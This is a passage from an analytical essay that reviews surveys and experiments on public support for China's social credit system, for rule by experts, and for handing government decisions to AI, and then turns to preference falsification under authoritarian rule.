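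Fifty-nine percent of respondents thought the central government should run a nationwide system, 17 percent wanted the government to work with private firms, 9 percent preferred local governments, and fewer than 2 percent preferred private companies. Kostka connects this with "hierarchical trust", the tendency of Chinese citizens to trust Beijing much more than their local officials. The schemes that existed differed from what most respondents wanted, because local governments ran the pilots and private companies ran the apps.

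Other evidence supports the respondents' account of their society. *What do young Chinese think about social credit?* (Rieger, Wang and Ohlberg, 2020) reports a survey of students in China, Germany and Taiwan that included a small trust game. Each student could take 3 euros for certain, or let a stranger receive 11 euros and decide how much to hand over. Only 22 percent of the Chinese students relied on the stranger, compared with 37 and 39 percent in the other two groups. The Chinese students were also the most likely to feel unsafe alone at night.

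*Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) reports a nationwide online survey of 2,028 internet users. Within China too, people who trusted others less were more supportive of social credit, because they believed that the system could make society more trustworthy. If a friend had a low score, 62 percent of respondents said they would look at the friend differently or hesitate to think well of them.

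But the Chinese government gives the same reason. *Protecting society from itself* (2026) examines discussion of social credit on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, between 2014 and 2021. The researchers read and classified more than 1,500 posts, drawn from almost 72,500. The dominant argument was that society had lost its norms and needed surveillance to restore them. State-linked accounts often attached this argument to news of fraud or public misbehaviour. Posts about fraud and punishment drew the most engagement, and private users passed the argument on to some extent.

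So a respondent who mentioned the lack of trust may have been describing her own experience, repeating the government's case for social credit, or both. The food scandals were real, and the students who kept their 3 euros were not repeating official claims. But the government also claims that social credit will fix the lack of trust, and hardly any respondents had seen enough of a government scheme to judge that.

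### Which punishments people support

People might approve of social credit in general but reject many of its specific measures. The sociologist Chuncheng Liu, who also worked on the Meritown study, avoided this problem by asking about particular measures, all taken from schemes that Chinese authorities were running or had proposed. His team at the University of California San Diego's China Data Lab surveyed 1,173 urban adults online between January and April 2020. SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* gives the share who somewhat or strongly supported each measure.

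| Measure | Support (percent) |
|---|---|
| **Behaviour to record** | |
| Misbehaving on trains | 75 |
| Spreading rumours online | 74 |
| Domestic violence | 71 |
| Misbehaving on the subway | 68 |
| Sorting household rubbish | 59 |
| Protesting or petitioning the government | 49 |
| **Punishment for a poor record** | |
| Exclusion from the civil service | 78 |
| Travel restrictions | 77 |
| Limits on promotion at work | 68 |
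| Publishing personal details on credit platforms | 59 |
| Restricted internet use | 48 |
| Publishing personal details in the offender's neighbourhood | 47 |
| Keeping the offender's child out of private schools | 42 |

In *How Chinese Citizens See Social Credit*, Liu finds that support for a punishment generally falls as the damage it does rises. Respondents minded publication on a national website less than publication their neighbours would see. Few supported punishing children, and Liu suspects this reflects a fear of collective punishment, which has a long history in China. Travel restrictions are an exception. They can do serious damage, but more than three quarters of respondents supported them, perhaps because people associated these restrictions with debtors who defy the courts. The least popular proposal was an official's idea of recording people who switch jobs.

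The answers about politics are harder to interpret. Support for recording "rumours" was 25 points higher than support for recording protests and petitions, although Chinese authorities can call any information they have not approved a rumour. The wording probably explains part of the difference. Still, 49 percent supported recording protests and petitions when the question named them openly, so they cannot have approved only because they had not been told that social credit might cover political conduct. (Liu's summary puts support for recording rumours at "over 40%", perhaps because it counts only strong supporters.)

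Supporters most often said that unruly people needed discipline and that the formal legal system had loopholes. Opponents complained of unclear rules and limits on personal freedom. As in Kostka's survey, support was higher among people with more income and education, but SCCEI explains this differently. It says the punishments fall mostly on marginal groups, so better-off people can support them at little risk to themselves. Liu also found that people with experience of commercial credit programmes were less supportive of state surveillance and punishment, which is hard to square with Kostka's idea that people approve because they enjoy the benefits. The two surveys may not conflict, since Kostka's question covered commercial schemes and Liu's covered only state ones, but Liu's finding means that liking Sesame Credit is weak evidence of liking the state's version.

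Members of the Communist Party were less supportive than other citizens, as were people whose relatives worked for government or political institutions. Liu points out that the state disciplines its own people more closely. In Rongcheng, the Party committee scored members on an additional scale, which required things like regular volunteering. Middle-ranking officials and their families get this extra scrutiny but lack the influence to escape it. Exclusion from the civil service, the most popular punishment in the survey, would also hurt them more than most people.

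### Where people had heard the other side

Rieger and colleagues asked about specific policies too, and told their respondents something about the risks. Between December 2018 and April 2019 they surveyed 215 students at three mainland universities, who read short descriptions of four measures based on real pilots:

1. People who phone a debtor first hear a message that the debtor is on a blacklist, and a request to persuade him to pay.
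2. Cameras with facial recognition detect traffic offences and fine the offender at once.
3. A single score for all kinds of behaviour decides what privileges a person has, such as booking high-speed trains.
4. A score based on behaviour decides who can get a loan.

Between 41 and 57 percent of the Chinese students rated each measure positively, compared with under 20 percent of the German students and 80 percent approval in Kostka's survey. The automatic fines were the most popular measure and the telephone message the least popular, with 31 percent against it. The Chinese students were judging particular measures rather than a general aim, and they were younger than Kostka's respondents. Either difference could explain their lower approval.

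The researchers then listed possible benefits and dangers of such systems and asked about the third measure again. Among the Chinese students, approval fell from 53 to 29 percent. No comparison group answered twice without seeing the arguments, so some students may have changed their answers only because they were asked again. But students in Taiwan, who followed the same procedure, did not change their judgement, and the Germans became slightly more favourable. The German result is weaker evidence, because so few Germans approved at the start that approval had little room to fall.

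Rieger and colleagues think censorship and one-sided coverage are the most likely explanation. About 30 percent of the Chinese students had never seen anything in the media about these measures, twice the German share, even though the measures were Chinese. But the figure was 29 percent in Taiwan, which has a free press, so not having heard of a policy is not in itself a sign of censorship. Better evidence is that the Chinese students who had seen reports remembered more positive ones than the other groups did.

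The Chinese students had not entirely absorbed the view of China's official media, which often discuss the misuse of personal data by companies and rarely, if ever, discuss misuse by the state. They rated government surveillance, and institutions that put their own interests first, as the greatest risks, and worried much less about companies.

Surveys about facial recognition in shops and housing estates are useful here because the Chinese press had openly criticised companies. In a 2019 poll by Nandu, a research centre attached to the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, about three quarters of Chinese respondents wanted an alternative to face scans. According to Sixth Tone's *User Concerns Over Facial Recognition High, China Survey Says*, 80 percent of respondents worried that poor security would leak their data, although 60 to 70 percent agreed that the technology was convenient and safe.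 CCAS, an Indian think tank, reports that 57 percent worried about records of their movements.

Opinion of facial recognition seems to have been more negative by January 2021, when the Beijing News Think Tank, part of a state media outlet, surveyed 1,515 people. According to iTnews Asia's *China residents against use of facial recognition tech*, 87 percent opposed facial recognition in commercial zones, 69 percent opposed it at the entrances to residential areas, and 51 percent felt they had been forced to use it. In Kostka's 2019 four-country survey, 71 percent of Chinese respondents had accepted private use of the technology. Some of that difference must come from wording, since "private use" includes unlocking one's own phone.

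Both polls came from media organisations that had been reporting on the subject, so their readers may have been unusually worried. Even so, Chinese respondents readily criticised a surveillance technology when the press had published the case against it and the target was a company. The press had published almost no such criticism of social credit.

### The experiment with 750 students

Xu, Kostka and Cao tested directly whether missing information was holding up support. In 2019 they recruited 750 students at three elite universities, in the east, north and west of China, and assigned each student at random to one of four conditions:

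- The control group received no additional information.
- The second group read about the part social credit plays in keeping order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident.
- The third group read about its use for political repression, for example by punishing a citizen who had criticised the government.
- The fourth group read about both.

The students then rated their support for the system.

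Average support for social credit was 7.5 out of 10. Information about political repression lowered it by 12 percent, or about 0.9 points, while information about social order did not raise it. SCCEI also reports that the repression text lowered support more among students who got their news only from state media than among those who also used other sources. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the text's "shock value" for people who knew less.

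Social order may still matter to supporters even though the text about it had no effect. These students had probably heard the official argument too often for one more example to change their views. If so, the control group's 7.5 already included that argument's effect, while the criticism was still new to many of them.

The researchers also read 646 television scripts and articles that mentioned social credit from China's three most important state outlets. Only 2.8 percent, or about 18 reports, had a negative tone, and just one of these touched on political repression, in a single sentence. The rest praised the system for building trust and maintaining order, or presented neutral facts. In both the student survey and the nationwide survey of internet users, people who had learned about social credit from state media supported it more.

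That last result is a correlation, and people may choose state media because they already trust the government. But the experiment shows that information itself affects support, at least among students, whose support fell when Xu and colleagues told them what state media leave out. Xu and colleagues also attribute people's ignorance to digital repression being aimed at particular people and hard for anyone else to see, so citizens could learn little about it from their surroundings even with a better press.

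In the Weibo study, few posts criticised social credit over privacy or control, and systematic deletion after publication could not account for this. The researchers found only anecdotal signs that some criticism had disappeared once it gained attention. Users may have censored themselves, or they may have had little to say about a system that most of them had never come across.

### How far the result reaches

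After the drop of 0.9 points, students who had read about the punishment of a government critic still leaned towards supporting the system, with an average of about 6.6 out of 10. This result does not suggest that Chinese support would collapse as soon as people learned the truth.

The effect of critical information on support for social credit may be larger than it looks. Xu and colleagues used one short text, and the students had seen years of favourable coverage. A free press would report such cases repeatedly, along with other complaints, such as mistakes in the data or the difficulty of clearing one's name. If many people are only just in favour, a small drop in average support can also move many of them out of the approving group. This may be why approval nearly halved in the survey by Rieger and colleagues after students read a fuller list of pros and cons. However, researchers usually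 measure such effects within minutes, and nobody knows how much of this one remained a month later.

The students also came from elite universities and did not resemble the nation as a whole, although randomisation made the four groups comparable with one another. They were probably already better informed than most people, so less of the text may have been new to them. The larger effect on students who relied on state media suggests that the national effect might be larger. However, students may also care more than other people about the freedom to criticise. In Liu's survey, about half of urban adults were willing to have protests and petitions recorded, which gives some reason to think that a text about a punished critic would not change many older people's views.

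Broader online samples are also unrepresentative. In *Appendices for Knowing is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka compare the 4,507 people in a more recent Chinese online experiment with the national population. In their sample, 62 percent had a university education, compared with 18 percent nationally. Only 8 percent lived in the countryside, compared with 36 percent, and a quarter belonged to the Communist Party, compared with 7 percent. If Kostka's and Liu's results hold generally, the excess of graduates and shortage of rural residents inflate support for social credit, while the excess of party members reduces it, so the true national figure is hard to estimate.

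A later experiment by a different team makes it less likely that the students were a special case. In *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system*, Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,600 people in China. Each participant read a description of the system, written in the style of either Western or Chinese media, that said it monitored either financial or social behaviour. The Western style lowered support only among participants who read that the system monitored social behaviour.

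Participants in the later experiment kept supporting a system that checks whether people pay their debts, even when it was described in hostile terms, but became less supportive of one that watches how people live. This answers the objection to the student experiment that people will turn against anything a researcher describes unpleasantly. Most of the reasons Kostka's respondents gave in 2018 concerned the kind of system that checks debts.

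These studies do not show whether approval is higher or lower today than in 2018. The rules have changed a great deal since then, and researchers have few ways to track opinion over time. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes a Vienna project that planned to repeat surveys on social credit, online and face to face, partly because such data from China are rare.

### Informed approval

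A person's approval of a system is informed if she knows the facts that matter to her own judgement of it. Someone who only cares about cheaper loans may need to know how the score affects lending, while someone who cares about free speech needs to know whether the score can be used to punish speech. Researchers can test whether approval is informed by telling people the facts they are missing and asking whether they still approve.

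By this test, only some of the support for social credit in China was informed or would have lasted if people had known more. The students in the experiment remained fairly supportive, and many of Liu's respondents supported harsh measures after reading exactly what those measures were. But nearly half of the approval for a general score disappeared when Rieger and colleagues mentioned its dangers. Kostka found that people were more likely to approve if they believed that commercial schemes calculated scores fairly and transparently, but they could not have known whether they were right, because the companies had not disclosed their algorithms.

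The test has a weakness, because someone must choose which facts to tell people. Xu and colleagues told students about a critic who was punished. This was possible, since some local schemes did penalise petitioners or protesters, but researchers know of no such rule in most schemes. A student in a city without one might have ended up thinking worse of her local scheme than it deserved. An honest account would say how often such punishment happens as well as that it can happen. State media fall much further short of this standard, with one sentence on repression in 646 reports.

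The wording of a question also affects what people think they are judging. *State surveillance in the digital age* (2024), a study of attitudes towards such systems, uses the term "trust register" for an official register that regulates people's financial, social, moral and political behaviour through penalties and rewards. People who approve of a system under that definition have accepted its reach into politics and morals. That is much more than people accept when they approve of "social credit" in a country where the phrase mostly brings to mind safe food and an app with discounts.

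The 80 percent of Kostka's respondents who approved of social credit must mostly have been approving of a commercial app they used every day and an official description that promised honest business and punishment for cheats, since so few people had noticed the government schemes themselves. People outside China also support policies they know only from what others tell them. Most supporters of food inspections, for example, have never watched one. Where the press is free, though, people who have suffered under a policy can usually get a hearing, which gives supporters a chance to change their minds. The Chinese respondents had little chance of hearing from a petitioner who had lost points. Their answers are good evidence that they wanted a more honest society and were willing to let the state pursue it, but not of what they thought about the schemes in Rongcheng or Meritown.

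People can also learn about social credit by living with it, and Liu's results suggest that this may reduce support. Party members, relatives of officials and users of commercial credit had the most reason to have noticed being scored, and all three groups were less supportive than other people. These groups differ from the rest in many ways, so Liu cannot show that contact with scoring lowered their support. Kostka similarly warned in 2018 that enthusiasm might fade once the schemes relied more on punishment and people experienced the results for themselves.

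## Willingness to be governed by experts or by AI

Cameras and blacklists leave officials in charge, so someone who approves of them may still not want software to govern her. Researchers have asked about this directly, but their questions often mix three wishes. Suppose a city has to choose the site of a new hospital. A resident who wants experts to decide would leave the choice to doctors and engineers, because she thinks councillors care too much about votes. One who wants AI to assist officials would let the council choose after software has forecast how long patients would travel to each site. One who wants AI to replace elected officials would let the software choose without the council.

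An AI-administered state could also keep its elections. Voters would still choose a parliament, but software would replace the civil servants who grant permits and benefits. The same people often give quite different answers when asked whether they support this and whether they support an algorithm in parliament.

### Rule by experts

Researchers asked about technocracy, rule by people chosen for expertise rather than by election, long before they asked about AI. The World Values Survey asks people to rate several ways of governing, including having experts, not the government, decide what is best for the country. People rate each option separately, so a respondent can call both expert rule and democracy good. Such a respondent may only mean that ministers should listen to people who know the subject.

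The political scientists Eri Bertsou and Daniele Caramani tried to measure technocratic attitudes in surveys of nine European countries. They divide these attitudes into a belief that expertise can solve political problems, a belief that an able few should decide for everyone else, and a dislike of party politics. Populists share the dislike of party politics, but they want ordinary people to decide. Disliking politicians is therefore not enough to make someone a technocrat, and someone who would give politicians' jobs to an algorithm may not think highly of algorithms.

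Most Singaporeans in a 2023 survey rejected rule by experts, even though their governing party has long recruited ministers for their academic and professional records. The Institute of Policy Studies questioned 1,000 citizens for the Asian Barometer, a survey of political attitudes. *Over 80% of S'poreans satisfied with how democracy works in S'pore* (Suresh, 2024) reports that between 72 and 74 percent disapproved of each of three ideas: getting rid of elections and parliament and having experts decide on the people's behalf, having a strong leader without parliament or elections, and allowing only one party to stand. About 81 percent were satisfied with the way democracy works in Singapore, though only 20 percent were very satisfied.

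These Singaporeans saw free elections as essential to democracy, along with basic necessities for all, law and order, and clean politics. They gave less weight to rights such as protesting or criticising the state. A quarter said that economic development was definitely more important than democracy. Many seem to want a competent government that they can also vote out. Someone who believes that elections already produce expert ministers has no reason to abolish elections for the sake of expertise, so respondents to the Asian Barometer could reject expert rule and still have a good deal of respect for experts.

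### Seats in parliament for an algorithm

The best-known figure on rule by AI comes from *European Tech Insights 2021*, one of a series of surveys by IE University in Spain. In January 2021 the researchers asked people how they would feel about having fewer national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI algorithm. The algorithm would have access to their data to "maximise your interests". The table shows the percentage in favour.

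| Country | Strongly in favour | Somewhat in favour | Total in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Spain | 34 | 32 | 66 |
| Italy | 29 | 30 | 59 |
| Estonia | 10 | 46 | 56 |
| Poland | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| France | 18 | 34 | 52 |
| Sweden | 10 | 37 | 47 |
| Germany | 15 | 31 | 46 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 38 | 44 |
| United States | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 27 | 31 |
| Average of the nine European countries | 16 | 35 | 51 |

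The survey had 2,769 respondents in 11 countries, or about 252 per country if the researchers divided them evenly. A random sample of that size has a 95 percent margin of error of about 6 points. The majority in Spain and the opposition in Britain are therefore clear, but in France, Poland, Sweden and Germany the true figure could be above or below half. The nine European samples together have a margin of about 2 points, so the 51 percent figure could also be slightly less than half.

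The formula accounts only for random error, and these were not random samples. Respondents belonged to panels that market research firms had recruited through social media, mailings and referrals, and they received small rewards for each survey. The researchers matched them to the population only by age and sex. Like the app users in the four-country survey on facial recognition, they may be keener on technology than other people.

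The question's wording probably raised support too. Having fewer politicians may appeal to people who have no view about AI, and respondents had to imagine an algorithm that already served their interests. They also couldn't answer "don't know", although 24 percent of Europeans did so when the same survey asked what governments should do about big technology companies. In China, citizens do not directly elect the national parliament and the Communist Party controls who gets into it, so a Chinese respondent who gave those seats to an algorithm would be giving up much less than a Spanish one.

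The university's press release, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, implied that respondents wanted to replace all MPs, but the survey question was about only some of the seats. The survey's 2019 edition found that 25 percent of Europeans were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country (quoted in Starke and Lünich, *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, 2020). The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) overstated this result in a similar way. It described a quarter of people as preferring AI to make policy decisions "instead of politicians", but someone can want an AI to make some important decisions and politicians to make the rest. The question and the list of countries both changed between the two editions, so the rise from 25 to 51 percent does not show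 that support doubled in two years.

### Confidence in AI or distrust of politicians

IE's researchers suspected that dissatisfaction with politicians had a lot to do with the answers. Oscar Jonsson, who worked on the 2021 survey, spoke of a "decades long decline of belief in democracy" and thought that people blamed politicians, according to NBC Washington. Diego Rubio, who directed the university's research centre in 2019, linked that year's result to growing mistrust of governments and politicians, TechCentral reported.

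In 2021, IE University asked Europeans whether they would rather have a human or an AI make certain decisions about them. Only 30 percent chose the AI for welfare payments, about a third for a work visa and a quarter for a mortgage, even though the researchers had introduced the question by saying that AI is often more accurate than humans. Since 51 percent would give parliamentary seats to an algorithm, at least 21 percent of Europeans would do that and still prefer a human to decide on their welfare payments. In China, 75 percent favoured the algorithm in parliament, but only 49 percent wanted an AI to decide on their mortgage.

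More respondents supported using the algorithm for legislation than for routine paperwork, the opposite of what one would expect if confidence in AI were their main reason. The result makes sense if many of them dislike politicians more than civil servants or bank clerks. But the two questions aren't quite comparable, because the parliament question left human members in place and the welfare question made people choose between a human and the algorithm. Some may also have felt safer giving an algorithm one vote among hundreds than sole control of their own income.

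### What the 58 percent means

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that gathers public views on AI, writes in its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* that "58% of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives". Its Global Dialogues are online discussions with survey questions, and each round in 2025 had about 1,000 participants from around 70 countries.

The 58 percent appears to be the share who trust chatbots, and it is not the share who trust them more than their representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, an article about the fourth round, reports that 58 percent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 percent trusted elected officials to do so. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked about different groups separately. Its *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes asking people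 how much they trusted or distrusted chatbots, asking the same about faith and community leaders, and then comparing the totals. CIP's other figures for trust in chatbots are similar. The index also gives 55 percent, Agnew, CIP's research director, gives 56.6 percent, and CIP's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* gives 50 percent over three rounds.

Because a person can trust both their chatbot and officials, or neither, the share of people who trust each does not show how many trust one more than the other. If 58 percent trusted their chatbot and 28 percent trusted officials, at least 30 percent trusted the chatbot but not officials.

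The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that about 37 percent of respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives. That share rose slightly from round to round during 2025. Because the question was direct, this is a better measure of willingness to be governed by AI than the 58 percent figure.

Trust in a chatbot may not transfer to an AI that governs. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025), a newsletter about technology and society, calls the comparison with politicians "apples-to-oranges" because chatbots have become constant companions that often flatter their users. A chatbot answers one person at a time and never has to raise one person's taxes to pay for another's operation. An AI that set a national budget would have to make such choices and disappoint people, as politicians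 do. In CIP's data, only about 34 percent trusted the companies that make the chatbots, and those companies might well supply a government's AI too.

### Which decisions people would hand over

Later surveys offered more choices, and most people chose arrangements that keep humans involved. In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024), respondents could accept a fully automatic AI, accept one with some human supervision, or oppose using AI at all. The survey covered more than 3,000 people in ten European countries, according to *Europeans don't trust AI when it comes to elections* (Davies, 2024). The table shows their answers in percent.

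| Decision | Fully automatic AI | AI with human supervision | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching job seekers with jobs | 24.5 | 54.4 | 21.1 |
| Managing city traffic | 22.8 | 54.6 | 22.6 |
| Processing tax returns | 16.2 | 48.7 | 35.1 |
| Deciding on welfare eligibility and amounts | 12.4 | 46.2 | 41.4 |
| Deciding on immigration visas | 9.8 | 39.6 | 50.6 |
| Deciding on parole | 7.9 | 28.1 | 64.0 |

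Supervised AI is the most popular option for the first four tasks, and fully automatic AI never gets more than a quarter. Opposition grows with the harm a mistake could do to one person, so it is higher for parole decisions, which can wrongly keep someone in prison for years or release a dangerous person, than for job suggestions, which might waste an afternoon. Views also differ widely between countries. In Britain, 61 percent opposed AI in welfare decisions even with supervision, whereas in Romania a majority accepted it even for parole.

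In the survey, 59 percent of respondents accept AI in welfare decisions, but nearly four fifths of them want supervision. "Some human supervision" could mean a caseworker who studies each file, or one who clicks through hundreds of recommendations a day. The survey does not show which kind respondents had in mind.

In IE University's survey, 86.5 percent of respondents said governments should get citizens' approval before using AI for these tasks, but 60.9 percent did not know that their government used AI in any public service. Just over a fifth would trust an app that knew their political opinions to vote for them. That share was 35 percent among people aged 18 to 24 and 9 percent among those over 65.

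IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) did not repeat the question about parliament, because the researchers write new questions each year. It asked 3,010 people in ten countries to choose between a human boss who sometimes made mistakes and an AI boss that never did, and 90 percent chose the human. Since the AI boss in the question made no mistakes, these respondents may have doubted that such a boss could exist, or they may have cared about something other than accuracy, such as dealing with a person who can understand them.

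The Collective Intelligence Project found much the same in the ninth round of its dialogues, with 1,103 participants. Asked how they would like their community's decisions to be handled, 3.7 percent wanted an AI to decide for them, 8.4 percent wanted another human to decide for them, and 49.7 percent wanted an AI that would help them understand the issues while they decided themselves. Even when asked to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans, 71 percent said it should never set a criminal sentence and 66 percent said it should never decide the rules that everyone lives under.

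In the same round, 37 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives. So at least a third of participants held this view without choosing an AI to decide in their representatives' place. Many people evidently separate the question of who would decide better from the question of who should decide, so it is risky to infer willingness to be governed by AI from a favourable opinion of its judgement.

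CIP's participants were not typical of the world's population. CIP recruited them for the ninth round through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Two thirds were under 35, and most were urban and used digital technology a lot. If such people are keener on AI than everyone else, the 3.7 percent is probably not too low.

Participants were open to a good deal of help from AI. For everyday administrative decisions, 45 percent would choose AI assistance and 27 percent human assistance, and 33 percent would rather have an AI apply existing rules quickly than sit through a longer meeting. Nearly half said a main reason they stayed out of community decisions was that their view would change nothing. Most of these participants wanted help to take part, although people who feel ignored might be expected to welcome an AI that decides for them.

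### Why trusting people are more hopeful and trusting countries are not

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, asked what people expect when their own governments use AI. The OECD says its 2025 trust survey covered representative samples in 33 member countries and five countries applying to join. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve each of six outcomes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as confident. These are the averages for the member countries, from the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026).

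| Expected outcome | Confident (percent) |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43 |
| Lower costs | 42 |
| Human oversight and final decisions in critical areas | 37 |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35 |
| Transparency about how AI is used | 34 |
| Protection of personal information | 32 |

People were thus more hopeful about results than about how the government would treat them. Thirty-five percent were not confident about any of the six outcomes, while 22 percent were confident about five or six. The OECD calls the 35 percent "very skeptical", which overstates it, because the group includes people who gave only neutral 5s or "don't know" answers. About a quarter of the answers to each question were of these two kinds.

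People who trusted their government were more hopeful about its use of AI, much as trusting people are more willing to accept surveillance. But countries with high trust were not necessarily more hopeful. Norway and Switzerland both usually rank high for trust in government, yet more than 40 percent of people in Norway expected none of the good outcomes, while people in Switzerland were notably positive, as were people in South Korea. The share expecting none was also above 40 percent in Iceland, Ireland, Estonia, the United Kingdom and some other countries.

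A pattern that holds within every country can vanish or reverse between countries. Suppose 80 percent of people in Country A trust the government, and 45 percent of the trusting and 25 percent of the distrustful are hopeful about government AI, so 41 percent are hopeful overall. In Country B, only 30 percent trust the government, but 65 percent of the trusting and 45 percent of the distrustful are hopeful, so 51 percent are hopeful overall. In both countries, trusting people are 20 points more likely to be hopeful than distrustful people, yet the country with less trust is more hopeful. This can happen when another factor raises or lowers hope across a whole country.

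The OECD suggests that experience with digital public services or cultural attitudes to new technology may explain the differences between countries, but it has not tested either. People may also compare AI with what they have now. Norwegians who already get fair and quick decisions from officials have little to gain from AI, whereas people who expect to pay bribes might hope to avoid them if software made the decisions. This would fit the strong support for algorithms in Spain, Italy and Romania in IE's surveys. It is a poor fit for Bulgaria, which does poorly in corruption rankings but was among the most sceptical countries in the OECD survey.

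Distrust of government can raise or lower support for AI, depending on who would control it. A person who thinks her government is corrupt has a reason to want an algorithm to replace its members, and a reason to fear what they would do with one. IE asked about replacing members of parliament and the OECD asked about government use of AI, so a rise in distrust could raise support in IE's survey and lower it in the OECD's. The OECD's question is usually closer to how an AI-administered state would work, because some government would have to buy the systems, set their aims and decide when to switch them off.

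Among the attitudes the OECD measured, the best predictor of hope about government AI was confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately. About three in ten people who said they could explain AI to someone else were very positive, compared with one in ten of those who didn't know the term. Older people, women, and people who feared discrimination were more sceptical, and the last group may have good reason to be. In the Netherlands, the OECD recounts, authorities wrongly accused 26,000 families of fraud after an algorithm singled out people with dual nationality or a migrant background.

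### Experiments on who decides

Surveys like these leave people to imagine the AI for themselves. In an experiment, researchers describe a particular arrangement, randomly vary one part of it, and compare the answers.

Starke and Lünich assigned 572 people online to read about one of three ways of dividing up the European Union's annual budget. In one, EU politicians decided alone. In another, an AI system decided alone, and in the third, the politicians chose among options that the system had suggested. The participants then judged three kinds of legitimacy: input legitimacy (whether citizens can influence the decision), throughput legitimacy (whether the process is open and accountable) and output legitimacy (whether the results are good). All three are forms of descriptive legitimacy, since the researchers measured what participants believed.

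Participants thought the existing arrangement, with politicians alone, was the most democratic, and they tended to see AI acting alone as illegitimate. They rated the mixed arrangement no differently from politicians alone on process and results, although Starke and Lünich had expected it to do worse on process. But if the researchers split the sample evenly, each group had about 190 people, and an experiment of that size will often miss a difference smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. The ranking still fits the IE table, where people accept AI much more readily with a human in charge.

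Starke and Lünich's study counts against the idea that people would welcome AI as a cure for bad politics. The EU has a reputation for being remote from its voters, and the participants could easily have decided that software would do no worse. Starke and Lünich conclude that people can see a system as illegitimate even when it is fair, transparent and accurate.

Most administrative decisions are less political than a budget. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked people in the United Kingdom about tax administration, welfare benefits and the assessment of risk before bail. Some read that humans did the work and others that AI did, with its efficiency as the selling point. Further versions of the AI text drew attention to one of three problems:

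- Officials may be unable to understand how the system reaches its decisions.
- The state may lose the staff and skills it would need to do the job without the system.
- Citizens may have no clear way to challenge a decision.

The problems come from principal-agent theory, which studies cases where one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, whom it cannot fully monitor. A government hires capable agents because they know more than it does, which also makes them hard to check. Wuttke and colleagues apply this theory to AI, although software has no interests of its own and instead goes wrong through poor data or badly chosen goals.

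When people read about the efficiency gains, they trusted government more but felt that citizens had less control. When the text mentioned one of the problems, trust and the feeling of control fell sharply in all three areas. Wuttke and colleagues describe a "failure by success", in which a government introduces AI, people like the faster service, the government extends the system, and people notice only later that nobody can explain its decisions or easily replace it.

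The drop in trust resembles the drop in support for social credit among Chinese students after they read about political repression. It also means a survey taken in the first years of a new AI service could overstate how favorably people will feel about it later. But people who have lived with such a system for years will have seen both its benefits and its problems, and their opinions might fall in between.

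*False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) reports an American experiment that offered 987 participants a more explicit trade-off. They were asked whether a public servant or an AI program should decide on welfare claims, on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Public servants would take eight weeks. The AI would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5 to 30 percent more claims. The experiment combined six speeds with six error rates, giving 36 possible trade-offs.

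Among the 506 people who answered from their own point of view, both speed and accuracy affected the choice. The standardised coefficients, which put the two effects on a common scale, were 0.40 for accuracy and 0.19 for speed, so a typical change in the error rate mattered about twice as much as a typical change in waiting time. People seem to value efficiency less than governments might hope, at least when they can see who is harmed by it.

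About a fifth of these participants said they claimed welfare, and they were more averse to the AI than the others over the 36 bargains, with a coefficient of −0.19. This result needs repeating, because only about 100 participants were claimants and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. But it is plausible, because claimants would lose their income if the AI wrongly rejected them, while most other people would only notice a cheaper service. Most of the population will never face the decision, so a population-wide average could show majority support for an AI that most of the people subject to it would refuse.

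### Albania's AI minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI minister, Diella, and Albanians had no vote on whether an AI should hold the post. The appointment therefore doesn't show that trust in chatbots is becoming a political reality, although Project Liberty's newsletter presents it as a sign of this.

Diella also took over less of the government's work than the title of minister suggests. It had started earlier in 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services, where it helped people find documents. As minister, its field was government contracting, which Rama wanted to free from corruption. People who distrust the officials who award contracts might well support that without wanting an AI to make laws. In October 2025 Rama announced plans for 83 more assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament, to follow debates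 and take notes.

Albania's AI "minister", Diella, assists elected officials, which is the arrangement most respondents prefer in the surveys. The title suggests the arrangement they reject, in which AI replaces those officials. Albanians who dislike how contracts are awarded can vote against Prime Minister Edi Rama but not against Diella.

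## Whether fear inflates stated support

The surveys discussed so far assumed that people answered sincerely. This is the second claim needed to get from a survey answer to a right to rule, and it is doubtful where the state punishes its critics, because people may be afraid to answer truthfully. Even people who feel safe may overstate their support out of politeness. Several teams have therefore tried to measure how far stated support in China and Russia exceeds private support. Their results differ considerably, and much of the dispute is about method.

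### Falsifying an opinion and keeping it to oneself

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification and used the idea to explain why communist rule in the Soviet bloc fell so quickly. People who disliked the regime praised it in public because the people around them did, which helped convince everyone else that it was popular. When a few stopped pretending, others learned that they were not alone, and support that had looked almost unanimous soon disappeared.

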